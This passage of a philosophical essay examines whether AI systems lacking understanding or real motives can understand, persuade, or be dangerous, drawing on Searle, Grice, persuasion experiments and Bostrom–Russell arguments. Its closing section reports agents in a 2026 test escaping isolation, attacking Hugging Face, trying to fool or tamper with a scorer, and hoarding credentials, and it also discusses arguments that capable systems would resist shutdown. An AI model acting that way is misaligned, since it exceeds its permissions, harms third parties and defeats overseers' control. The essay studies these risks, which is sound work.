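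This finding is a problem for judging models by exam results. An exam tests only a sample of what a student should know, and it works because people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. If a model misunderstands things in ways that no person would, its exam answers may not predict how it will answer other questions. For example, a chatbot might explain a company's bereavement policy correctly but fail to recognize that a customer is bereaved.

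These were 2025 models, so we can't infer from their potemkin rates how often GPT-6 Astra makes the same kind of mistake. Opus 5's results on Witness show that competence could still be brittle in July 2026. But that failure differs in an important way, because Opus 5 did badly at a game with unfamiliar rules, whereas GPT-4o misapplied a rule it had just stated.

### What a success shows

If a machine does something that someone said no machine could do, the prediction was wrong, but it doesn't follow that the machine understands. Searle could accept every result from the Turing tests, since he assumed that the Chinese room would pass.

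People who thought that a lack of understanding must show in performance are in a harder position than Searle. Suppose a critic argued like this before the tests:

- Only something that understands people could pass for one in conversation.
- Machines don't understand people.
- So no machine will pass for a person in conversation.

Once machines pass, the critic has to give up one of the first two claims. Harnad still holds the second. A functionalist might instead keep the first and conclude that machines do understand people, at least a little. We can't tell from the test result which of them is right. Segersven and Henttonen think that people who call a pass mere mimicry underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation takes, but Searle would say that his objection isn't about competence.

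The critic can also say that the test was too easy. That is fair when the prediction included a harder test from the start, as Harnad's did, but less convincing if the critic raises the standard every time a machine meets it.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) recommends separating the question of which tasks a system can reliably perform from the question of whether it has beliefs or desires. This would prevent a common mistake, in which people refuse to believe that a machine has done something because they are sure it has no mind.

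### What a failure shows

Failures are harder to interpret than successes because a system might fail for many reasons. *Understanding Is a Process* recommends a series of tests to find where a system succeeds and fails across different aspects of understanding. The resulting pattern is more informative than a single score, but we still have to explain it.

One useful method is to change something that nobody thinks would add understanding, and see whether the failure disappears. OpenAI did this by accident with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent on the games in early July and 38.3 per cent three weeks later, because it could then keep its notes. Searle wouldn't think that the man in the Chinese room understood any more Chinese if he could keep his notes, so a lack of understanding was a poor explanation for that part of the failure. Following Lin's advice to describe the whole system,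 including its memory and tools, whenever we describe what a model can do would have avoided the mistake of blaming the first score on a lack of understanding.

People may still disagree about which change matters. The Decoder took Opus 4.6's score of 97.1 per cent on a familiar game to show that the model could perceive the games well enough and that its problem was strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do on ARC-AGI-3. Both could be right about different systems. Either way, poor perception and poor planning are different faults from lacking intentionality.

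The potemkin results are the best evidence for the critics, because the obvious alternative explanations fit them less well. GPT-4o had just given the definition, so it had the information it needed and didn't have to remember it for long. If a student defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to produce a rhyme, we would say that she had learned the definition by heart without understanding it. Training might still explain the failure, because definitions of rhyme schemes are common in training data, and producing a good rhyme takes a different kind of practice. A model also splits text into fragments and may never have learned how some of them sound. We could test this explanation by training the model on rhymes and checking whether it also stopped making mistakes with other concepts.

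But GPT-4o may have failed because it really didn't understand rhyme, in the sense that it could define the concept but not use it. That is the sense that matters to the company, but it isn't what Searle meant. In his sense, a program that used every concept correctly would still understand nothing. So potemkin failures show that models lacked an ability, but not that they failed because their states weren't about anything.

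On Searle's view, running a program doesn't give a system original intentionality, so if Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are nothing more than programs, they both lack it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and a lack they share can't explain that difference.

A critic might answer that lacking intentionality is a handicap that enough training can partly overcome. Machines without it would then need far more examples than people do, or would remain slightly worse however much they trained. This hypothesis is sensible, and language models do read far more than any person could, but it doesn't predict a fixed limit. Astra also didn't seem to need extra practice once it was playing, since it usually learned the new games in fewer actions than people did.

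Strong evidence of a real limit would be a failure that every model shares and that persists after engineers improve the models' training, memory and tools. Failure at open-ended research could meet that standard. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had tools and could do the engineering, but their results were uninteresting, and a second company's model did no better. The next step would be to train agents on many research projects, with experienced researchers criticising each one, and then give them new questions. If their results were still uninteresting, Dreyfus's suggestion that a machine needs concerns of its own would be considerably more plausible.

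## Whether a system that means nothing can persuade

Experts decide whether a research agent's results are any good, but persuasion has a simpler test, which is what the listener thinks afterwards. If the customer who wrote to cancel her subscription decides to keep it, experts can't overrule her by pointing out that the chatbot's arguments were poor. Still, many people would hesitate to say that the chatbot persuaded her if it meant nothing by what it wrote.

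### Grice's photograph and drawing

If "persuade" refers only to an effect, even a cold morning can persuade you to wear a coat. Persuasion as an act seems to require an intention, and the philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what that intention might be.

In a 1957 article, Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning. If a child's spots mean measles, she has measles. But three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted and some seats are empty. Charles Stevenson had proposed, roughly, that an expression means whatever it tends to make people believe. Sacramento State's *Philosophy of Language* sets out Grice's objection that this is too general. A customer who reads "Your plan renews on Friday" may well start to believe that she spends too much money, but the sentence doesn't mean that.

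Grice proposed that a speaker means something by her words when she intends three things:

- that her listener will come to believe it;
- that he will recognise that she intends this;
- that recognising it will be part of his reason for believing it.

One of Grice's examples shows why he added the third condition. Suppose you want a man to know that his wife is having an affair. You could show him a photograph of her with her lover, or you could draw the same scene. The photograph would convince him even if he found it in the street, so it doesn't matter what you intended. He learns nothing from the drawing unless he realises that you are trying to tell him something, and trusts you. Grice held that you mean something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

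The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes rivals to Grice's account that explain meaning by an expression's function or by the social norms for using it, and a chatbot's words might have a meaning on one of those. If Grice is right, a chatbot with no intentions means nothing, so it can't persuade anyone in the act sense, though the customer may still stay. Whether the missing intentions affect how many customers stay depends on whether a chatbot's messages work more like the photograph or more like the drawing.

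### What the speaker has to contribute

Suppose the customer writes that her subscription costs too much, and the chatbot replies that there is a plan at half the price. She understands the reply, believes it, works out what she would save and decides to stay. All of these steps happen in her mind, and the chatbot only has to produce a suitable sentence.

To do that, it needs information about the plans and some way of predicting which facts will matter to her. A good human agent makes the prediction by understanding the customer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a second model instead. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's political opinion would change. At each turn, a language model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one the second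 model scored highest. This increased the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on people's opinions from about 6 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Functionalists might say that the second model understood a little about people. Searle would deny this, but he would have no reason to expect a smaller effect.

The customer also has to believe the reply. She might check the price on the company's website or take the chatbot's word for it, as the husband takes yours when you hand him the drawing. Taking its word may depend on her thinking that someone is sincerely telling her something, but she can be wrong about that and still be persuaded, as victims of confidence tricks are.

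A lack of understanding might make a chatbot less persuasive in two ways. The chatbot might choose its replies badly, especially when someone raises an objection it hasn't encountered before. Or people might discount what it writes because they know nobody means it.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theorists have a reputation for ignoring evidence, and they often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, then argued with some of them about that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. The researchers told all the participants that they were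 talking to an AI.

People whose theory the model had challenged believed it about 20 per cent less afterwards, while belief in the control group hardly changed. In the first of the two main experiments, the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded when they contacted people again two months later. Even people with very little trust in AI became less sure of their theories. *Just the facts* describes a later experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, in which the effect remained despite most of the changes to the conversation.

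The exact figures in the 2024 paper are unreliable. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Science issued an expression of concern. Meagan Phelan, who summarised the problem for the journal's publisher, said the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The average reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent and still lasts two months.

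Even after a reduction of that size, most participants still believed their conspiracy theories. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, that the longings that attract people to these theories remain. Perhaps a friend who understood those longings would have done better than GPT-4 Turbo, but we can't tell from this experiment because it didn't include any human persuaders.

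In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate online with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7 per cent higher than in debates between two people. If the chance was 50 per cent with a human opponent, it would be just under 65 per cent with GPT-4. The estimate is rough, and the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 per cent. Without the personal information, GPT-4's lead over people was small enough to be due to chance. Having the information did not make human debaters more persuasive.

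Salvi and colleagues concluded that language models can out-persuade people by tailoring arguments to their audience, but in much larger experiments, tailoring mattered very little. If it did matter much, that would challenge critics who think you have to understand someone to tailor an argument to her.

### Persuading with facts

The second model that scored replies was only one part of the 2025 project by Hackenburg and colleagues. Altogether, 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and averaged about nine minutes. Each time, the researchers gave the model a position and one of eight instructions on how to argue for it. They measured how persuasive the models were by comparing people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

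The most effective of the eight instructions was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two other instructions made the model engage more with the person. One was moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which means asking people about their experiences and listening without judgment. Both did worse than the simple instruction, though someone who thinks persuasion takes understanding might expect them to do best. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average.

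The models might have been bad at deep canvassing because they lack understanding. People may open up to a canvasser partly because she has had real experiences, and a model can only make them up. But if this is a limit, the models avoided it by using a method that doesn't require experiences.

That method made the models less accurate. Across all the conversations, a fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

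A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change in their opinions.

### Debate champions and canvassers

None of these experiments compared a model with highly skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm.

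Each persuader exchanged text messages with people about one of ten policies of the kind that might come up in an election. The debaters chose the policies. They were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did compared with the AI. The people in these conversations didn't know whether they were texting with a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

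The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions on average, compared with a nonpolitical chat, and how much more the AI systems changed them.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

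For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations, see how far each had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then used more facts, but their results didn't improve significantly. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance.

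The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims were also more persuasive.

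The coached debaters presumably understood the policies and the people they were writing to, while the slowed-down AI, on Searle's view, understood neither. If understanding made a large difference to persuasion, the debaters should have won once speed and length were equal, but they only tied. They took fewer turns to do it, averaging 4.7 against the AI's 6.4. At the lengths they were writing, that is roughly 280 words from a debater and 350 from the AI, so a debater's words may have counted for slightly more. But the AI could draw on a far larger stock of facts, which may have made up for whatever understanding would have contributed.

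Persuading people to give money might take more than facts. In a further experiment, 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more. People also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

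Canvassers usually work in person, where they can smile and people may find it awkward to close the door on them. In the experiment, they typed to strangers who were paid to take part, and people might respond differently to someone they knew. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to speech, or to conversations between people who already trust each other.

Although the AI systems persuaded people better than experts did, the effects had also mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, there was no detectable effect on whether people would donate again.

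### When people know it's a machine

Nobody told the participants in the 2026 experiments who was writing to them. If they had known it was a machine, they might have given its arguments less weight. The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and many people hope labels will protect readers from manipulation.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. In the first group, 94.6 per cent believed the label.

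The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose about 1 point less among readers who thought a machine had written the message than among those who thought a person had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 3 points, so it doesn't rule out a small reduction in persuasion from the AI label. Among older readers, support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

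Other researchers have found larger penalties. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. But how persuasive people think a message is may differ from how much it changes their minds, which is what Gallegos and colleagues measured. Costello's participants knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, and their beliefs still changed.

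Sympathy, by contrast, seems to help more when people believe it comes from a person. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received empathic responses written by AI, some labelled as human and others as AI. In one experiment that Nautilus describes, 1,000 people wrote about a recent emotional experience and received a ChatGPT-style reply. Those who thought a person had written the reply felt better than those who thought ChatGPT had.

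Rubin and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People also found a reply less supportive if they merely suspected that someone had used AI to help write it. People who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human, even if it meant waiting.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent research, reports that people tend to rate AI's words as more empathic than words written by people, but rate the same words lower when they believe an AI wrote them. Claude's high score for empathy in the charity experiment fits this pattern, since the people who gave it didn't know what they were talking to.

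### Why a label spoils sympathy but not an argument

Grice's example helps to explain how both sets of results can be true. A message about a policy works largely like the photograph. If it contains a fact about how much money college sport brings in, that fact is a reason to pay the athletes regardless of who mentions it. The reader has to trust that the fact is correct, but she can trust a machine to get facts right, as she trusts a satnav to give the right directions.

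A condolence is more like the drawing. When the chatbot writes to the widow, "I'm so sorry about your husband", she learns nothing new. If a friend had written the same sentence, she would have learned that the friend cared about her and might help if she needed it. Anat Perry, a psychologist who worked on the empathy studies, has proposed a similar explanation. As *why your brain doesnt trust robot hugs* (2026) summarises it, we learn from empathy where we stand with another person. If the message is labelled "AI", the widow knows that there is no such person, so she can't learn from it where she stands with anyone.

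The two kinds of study also measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues asked people whether they supported a policy, while Rubin and colleagues asked how a message made them feel. A person can accept an argument without thinking that its author cares about her. We might therefore expect labels to reduce persuasion when it depends on a personal relationship, as when someone says "Trust me, I've been through this". Gallegos and colleagues similarly suspect that their messages remained persuasive despite the label because they relied on evidence, and that a label would weaken a more personal, human-sounding message more.

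This is one of the clearest ways lacking a mind could make a chatbot less effective, but the disadvantage depends on what people believe. Machines wrote all the replies in the empathy studies, so the replies people valued more had no more care behind them than the rest. A chatbot that passes itself off as human gets the full benefit of sympathy it doesn't have, and if a grieving customer wrongly suspects that a kind human agent is a chatbot, the agent's sympathy will comfort her less. An honest chatbot is still at a disadvantage, which the company can avoid by having a person write to the customer or by lying to her about who wrote the message.

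### Indifference to truth

Some people accept that chatbots are persuasive but object to how they persuade. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that we should call ChatGPT's false statements "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word, rather than hallucinations or lies. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth because he wants to hide it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that the bullshitter instead hides his "enterprise", or what he is up to.

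Because a chatbot may have no intentions, Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguished two kinds of bullshit. One requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims, while the other requires only indifference to truth. According to beSpacific's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, they thought language models clearly produce at least one kind. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. The objection has some force, because a chatbot that can't care about anything is indifferent to truth only in the way a thermometer is, and thermometers are usually right. How often a chatbot's claims are false depends on its training and instructions.

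In the 2026 experiments, people mostly didn't notice when a speaker had no regard for truth, or stop listening when it didn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the other person felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally associated with a change of opinion.

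The same seems to happen with shopping. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study with 70 participants. Those who read AI-written summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 84 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the original reviews. The AI had changed the sentiment of about a quarter of the reviews. The study was small and relied on what people said they would do, but the readers evidently could not tell that anything was missing.

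So a persuader's indifference to truth needn't make it less persuasive, at least in a single conversation, but it doesn't follow that falsehood helps. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims, but was no more persuasive than when it was told to use facts. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. Since most of the claims in these experiments were accurate, we don't know how persuasive a model would be if most of its claims were false.

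Indifference to truth is probably a bigger handicap when somebody checks the claims. A customer who stays because of a discount that doesn't exist will find out when the bill arrives, and an opponent in a debate can point out a mistake straight away. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions they favoured than for positions they didn't, and presents this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

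A model may argue more persuasively for the position it favours because its training supplied more and better arguments for that position. If so, the finding doesn't count against the bullshit account, even though we would expect someone who doesn't care about the truth to argue equally well for either side. We could test this by training a model on equally good arguments for both sides and checking whether it was still more persuasive on one of them. If it was, we would have better evidence that something like conviction was helping it.

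### Who does the persuading?

Another way to deny that chatbots persuade people is to say that human beings persuade through them, as a writer persuades through a letter. A language model learned from text that people wrote, and other people told it what to argue for. Perhaps the customer changed her mind because of these people, and the chatbot only delivered their message.

The people who wrote the training text are weak candidates for Grice's speaker, who intends her listener to believe something. Most of them had no opinion about this customer's subscription, and some may have argued against what the model now uses their words to support. It is also hard to find a message that they wrote and the model delivered. When GPT-4 Turbo argued against old conspiracy theories, it could draw on decades of debunking articles. But New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes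 later experiments in which models argued with people about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments began so soon after each event that even the investigators knew very little, and nobody had yet written most of the rebuttals. The models could still counter people's theories about what had happened.

The designers are better candidates. A person who puts up a poster can intend every passer-by to believe it without knowing who they will be. Similarly, a company's managers can intend each customer who talks to the chatbot to decide to stay. If the customer realises the company wants this, the managers also meet Grice's second condition. So it makes sense to say that the company used a chatbot to persuade her, and to hold the company responsible for how it did so.

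But the managers intended only the conclusion. They didn't know that this customer would complain about the price, and they never read the argument that changed her mind. If she says the point about the family plan convinced her, no human made that point to her. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers likewise told the models which position to argue for, but the models supplied the arguments. Crediting the researchers with these conversations wouldn't explain why the models did better than debaters who wanted to win just as much.

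If we say the company persuaded her, then the chatbot's lack of intentions doesn't limit what the company can do with it. The chatbot lets managers argue with a thousand customers at once, which they couldn't do before, and it doesn't need to mean anything because the managers already mean what it tells customers.

It is harder to identify a persuader when nobody wanted to change anyone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on how ordinary chatbots can shift people's political views even when they aren't instructed to persuade. A voter might ask a chatbot to explain a tax proposal and come away opposed to it, though neither she nor the company intended that. If the chatbot has no intentions, nobody persuaded her in Grice's sense, but she may vote differently because of what she read.

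## Whether a system without real motives can be dangerous on its own

A chatbot can turn a voter against a tax proposal without anyone wanting it to. Some people fear that a much more capable machine could likewise do enormous harm that nobody intended. Searle thought a popular version of this fear rested on a mistake about minds.

### Searle's review of Bostrom

In October 2014, Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for The New York Review of Books. Bostrom asks what would happen if machines became far better than people at planning and science. His favourite example is a machine programmed to make as many paperclips as it can. The machine predicts that people will object when it starts turning the galaxy into paperclips, so it kills them.

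Searle replied that there is no real danger of "superintelligent computers rising up and killing us, all by themselves". His argument goes roughly like this:

- A machine would set out on its own to destroy us only if it had a motive, such as malice.
- The motive would have to be real, and without consciousness no motive is real.
- Computers are not conscious.
- So computers will not set out on their own to destroy us.
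- So we are in no real danger of computers killing us by themselves.

Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognised. He also repeated his earlier concession that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious if it can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess. But he thought that although we can design a machine to behave as if it hated us, it wouldn't actually hate us, because it would have no desires.

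In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine gives a sympathetic version of the argument. An animal's nervous system processes information and controls other systems, such as the feet and the heart, but it also produces consciousness, and with it desire and suffering. We have built machines that process information and control other systems, but none that are conscious. Levine concludes that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs. If we write their instructions so that we stay in charge, they won't mind, because they don't want anything.

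This comparison leaves out an important difference between computers and furniture. A table doesn't react to our plans for it, but a chess program keeps changing its moves in response to its opponent's until the game ends. Levine himself counts controlling other systems among the jobs machines can do.

### Decisions without malice

Bostrom had tried to avoid this dispute. In a 2015 reply to Searle, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that the book's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a machine is conscious. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he makes no assumption about whether it could have "true intentionality". Unlike Searle, he thought it could, but the question seemed to him irrelevant to the book. Searle's review mentions neither passage.

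Replying to sceptics in *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By a high-quality decision he meant one with a good expected outcome, as measured by the objective people have given the machine. This is a problem because people find it very hard to write down everything they care about.

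Suppose a company tells its chatbot to maximise the number of customers who keep their subscriptions, and lets it decide how long to keep them waiting before processing a cancellation. For every extra minute, one customer in a thousand gives up and stays. The company cares about its customers' time, but the objective gives that time no weight. Another minute therefore always improves the score, so the chatbot keeps people waiting for hours, even though it has nothing against them.

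Russell put this more generally. If an objective depends on only some of the things that a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If we care about one of those, we may hate the result.

He also argued that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help with its task. This answers Levine's point that computers wouldn't object to our staying in charge. A chess program moves its king out of check because every plan for winning requires the king, and it can do this without fear. Similarly, a system might avoid being switched off, without resenting anyone, if it could predict that it would complete less of its task if it were off.

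MIRI also used a chess example, in which you are a piece on a human chessboard and Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that will crush you if it reaches your square. You would want to know what outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, but you wouldn't care much whether it meets Searle's definition of a chess player.

In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes, which cost the firm 440 million dollars before tax. The programs weren't malicious. They efficiently did what the code specified, which the programmers hadn't intended.

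The Knight Capital case doesn't refute Searle by itself. It shows that a machine can do great damage without a motive, but so can a burst dam. People who talk about computers rising up mean a machine that pursues a result and adjusts when people get in its way. Nothing in the Knight case suggests that the firm's programs would have resisted being switched off. Deep Blue did adjust to Kasparov's moves, but it could act only on a chessboard. To reach Bostrom's conclusion, we have to suppose that a machine could combine Deep Blue's persistence with the access to the world that Knight's programs had, across a much wider range of activities.

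Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, objects to a different passage. Searle had written that a project to build an artificial brain has to get the inner processes right, and that otherwise "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard thinks this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. This is a little unfair to Searle, who was discussing how to build something conscious, and behaviour may well be a poor guide to that. But Hibbard is right about danger. One of his examples is a computer that modifies whoever approves its actions. If a company rewarded its chatbot for satisfied customers, the chatbot might learn to make customers easier to satisfy instead of serving them better, which would be worrying whether or not it meant to do so.

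### From "no real motive" to "no such effect"

Searle's premises support the claim that computers will not set out to destroy us, if setting out to do something requires a real desire to do it. This is a claim about acts. His last step is to a claim about effects, that computers won't kill us by themselves. Compare an argument about tigers:

- Only someone who understands that killing is wrong can commit murder.
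- Tigers don't understand this.
- So tigers will not murder us.
- So we are in no danger of being killed by tigers.

The last step fails because people can die without anybody murdering them. To repair the argument, Searle would have to add that nothing could destroy us, unprompted, without a real motive. He gives no reason to believe this, and it is hard to reconcile with what he says about aeroplanes and chess. If a computer can win at chess without wanting to win, he needs to explain why it couldn't defeat us at something else without wanting to.

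In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström grants that computers have no desires, and uses "z-desires" ("z" for "zombie") for whatever plays the same part in producing their behaviour. Searle admits that a silicon chip might in principle match a brain's outward behaviour. A person can come to want to wipe out humanity, just as she can come to want Manchester United to win the league. A computer that duplicates her behaviour can therefore come to z-want either and will then act as she would, so Searle has to accept this or withdraw his admission.

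Häggström argues that machines can form goals we didn't give them, which a defender of Searle might say takes a real mind. His example is a chess program that improves by playing against itself. It might start giving a high value to certain positions with both rooks on the c-file, and so move its rooks there whenever it can, though no programmer told it to. It would then have formed a z-desire about rooks in order to satisfy its z-desire to win. In Bostrom's story, the paperclip machine likewise forms its z-desire to get rid of us in order to make paperclips.

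This seems right, though it establishes less than Häggström's conclusion might suggest. A program that discovers something useful about rooks is far less capable than one that could defeat humanity. The example shows only that the "z" would not protect us if somebody built the second kind, not that anyone will.

Perhaps Searle never meant to take the last step. He introduced the point about consciousness by saying "if we are worried about a maliciously motivated superintelligence", and his argument may be sound if malice is the only worry. But it then doesn't apply to Bostrom's example, in which a machine without malice gets rid of people because they get in the way of making paperclips.

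### Resentment and responsibility

Searle's argument works against some forecasts. MIRI describes a familiar Hollywood plot in which machines become more intelligent and therefore more like us, until they acquire pride, anger or greed and rebel against their masters. If computers can't feel anything, they won't rebel out of humiliation.

We don't need Searle's view of consciousness to reject this plot. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker asks why a very intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. He says that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, and that our own taste for domination comes from natural selection. Someone who thinks machines could have real desires can accept both points. MIRI adds that invasive species drive out their competitors without hating them, and suggests that comparing AI to wild animals is more useful than comparing it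 to bad people.

Language models learn from writing that includes plenty about humiliation and revenge, a complication that nobody in the 2014 debate discussed. A model might therefore produce the words of a resentful person and, if it controls anything, take the actions that usually go with them. Searle could say that this was only z-resentment. His argument rules out forecasts based on what machines would feel, but we still have to find out how much human behaviour they have picked up.

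Searle was also right that we shouldn't blame the machine. If a computer has no motives, it can't be guilty of anything, and any responsibility belongs to people, as Air Canada found when it tried to deny responsibility for what its chatbot said. Ned O'Gorman accepted much of what Searle said about computers but wasn't reassured. He argued in The Hedgehog Review that our habit of ascribing human agency to computers was a greater danger than any future machine with a real mind. For example, this habit could let a company shift blame to its computers.

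O'Gorman also discussed Searle's comparison between an artificial heart, which pumps blood, and a computer model of a heart, which doesn't. Searle used it to explain why a computer model of the brain wouldn't be conscious. O'Gorman pointed out that even an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does, and asked whether it could skip a beat in a moment of terror. A machine might likewise duplicate our ability to plan without our capacity for hatred, and planning would be enough for most of the harm that worried Bostrom.

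### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each task required a model, acting as an agent, to exploit a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards so that the agents wouldn't refuse. It had also tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

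What happened is hard to describe without words like "believed" and "wanted". Anyone who agrees with Searle can write "z-believed" and "z-wanted" instead.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible, though the people who wrote the test hadn't realised this. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to work out the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although in July OpenAI (2026) had thought they were after the solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had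 found the answer, so the attack did nothing for the agents' scores.

Nobody has found any sign of malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. In one record that OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then continued, "Yet goal solution." This evidence makes it hard to accept Fortune's further claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

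Russell's description fits this well. The objective was to pass a test, and it gave no weight to the security of an unrelated company. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which is close to Russell's prediction about resources.

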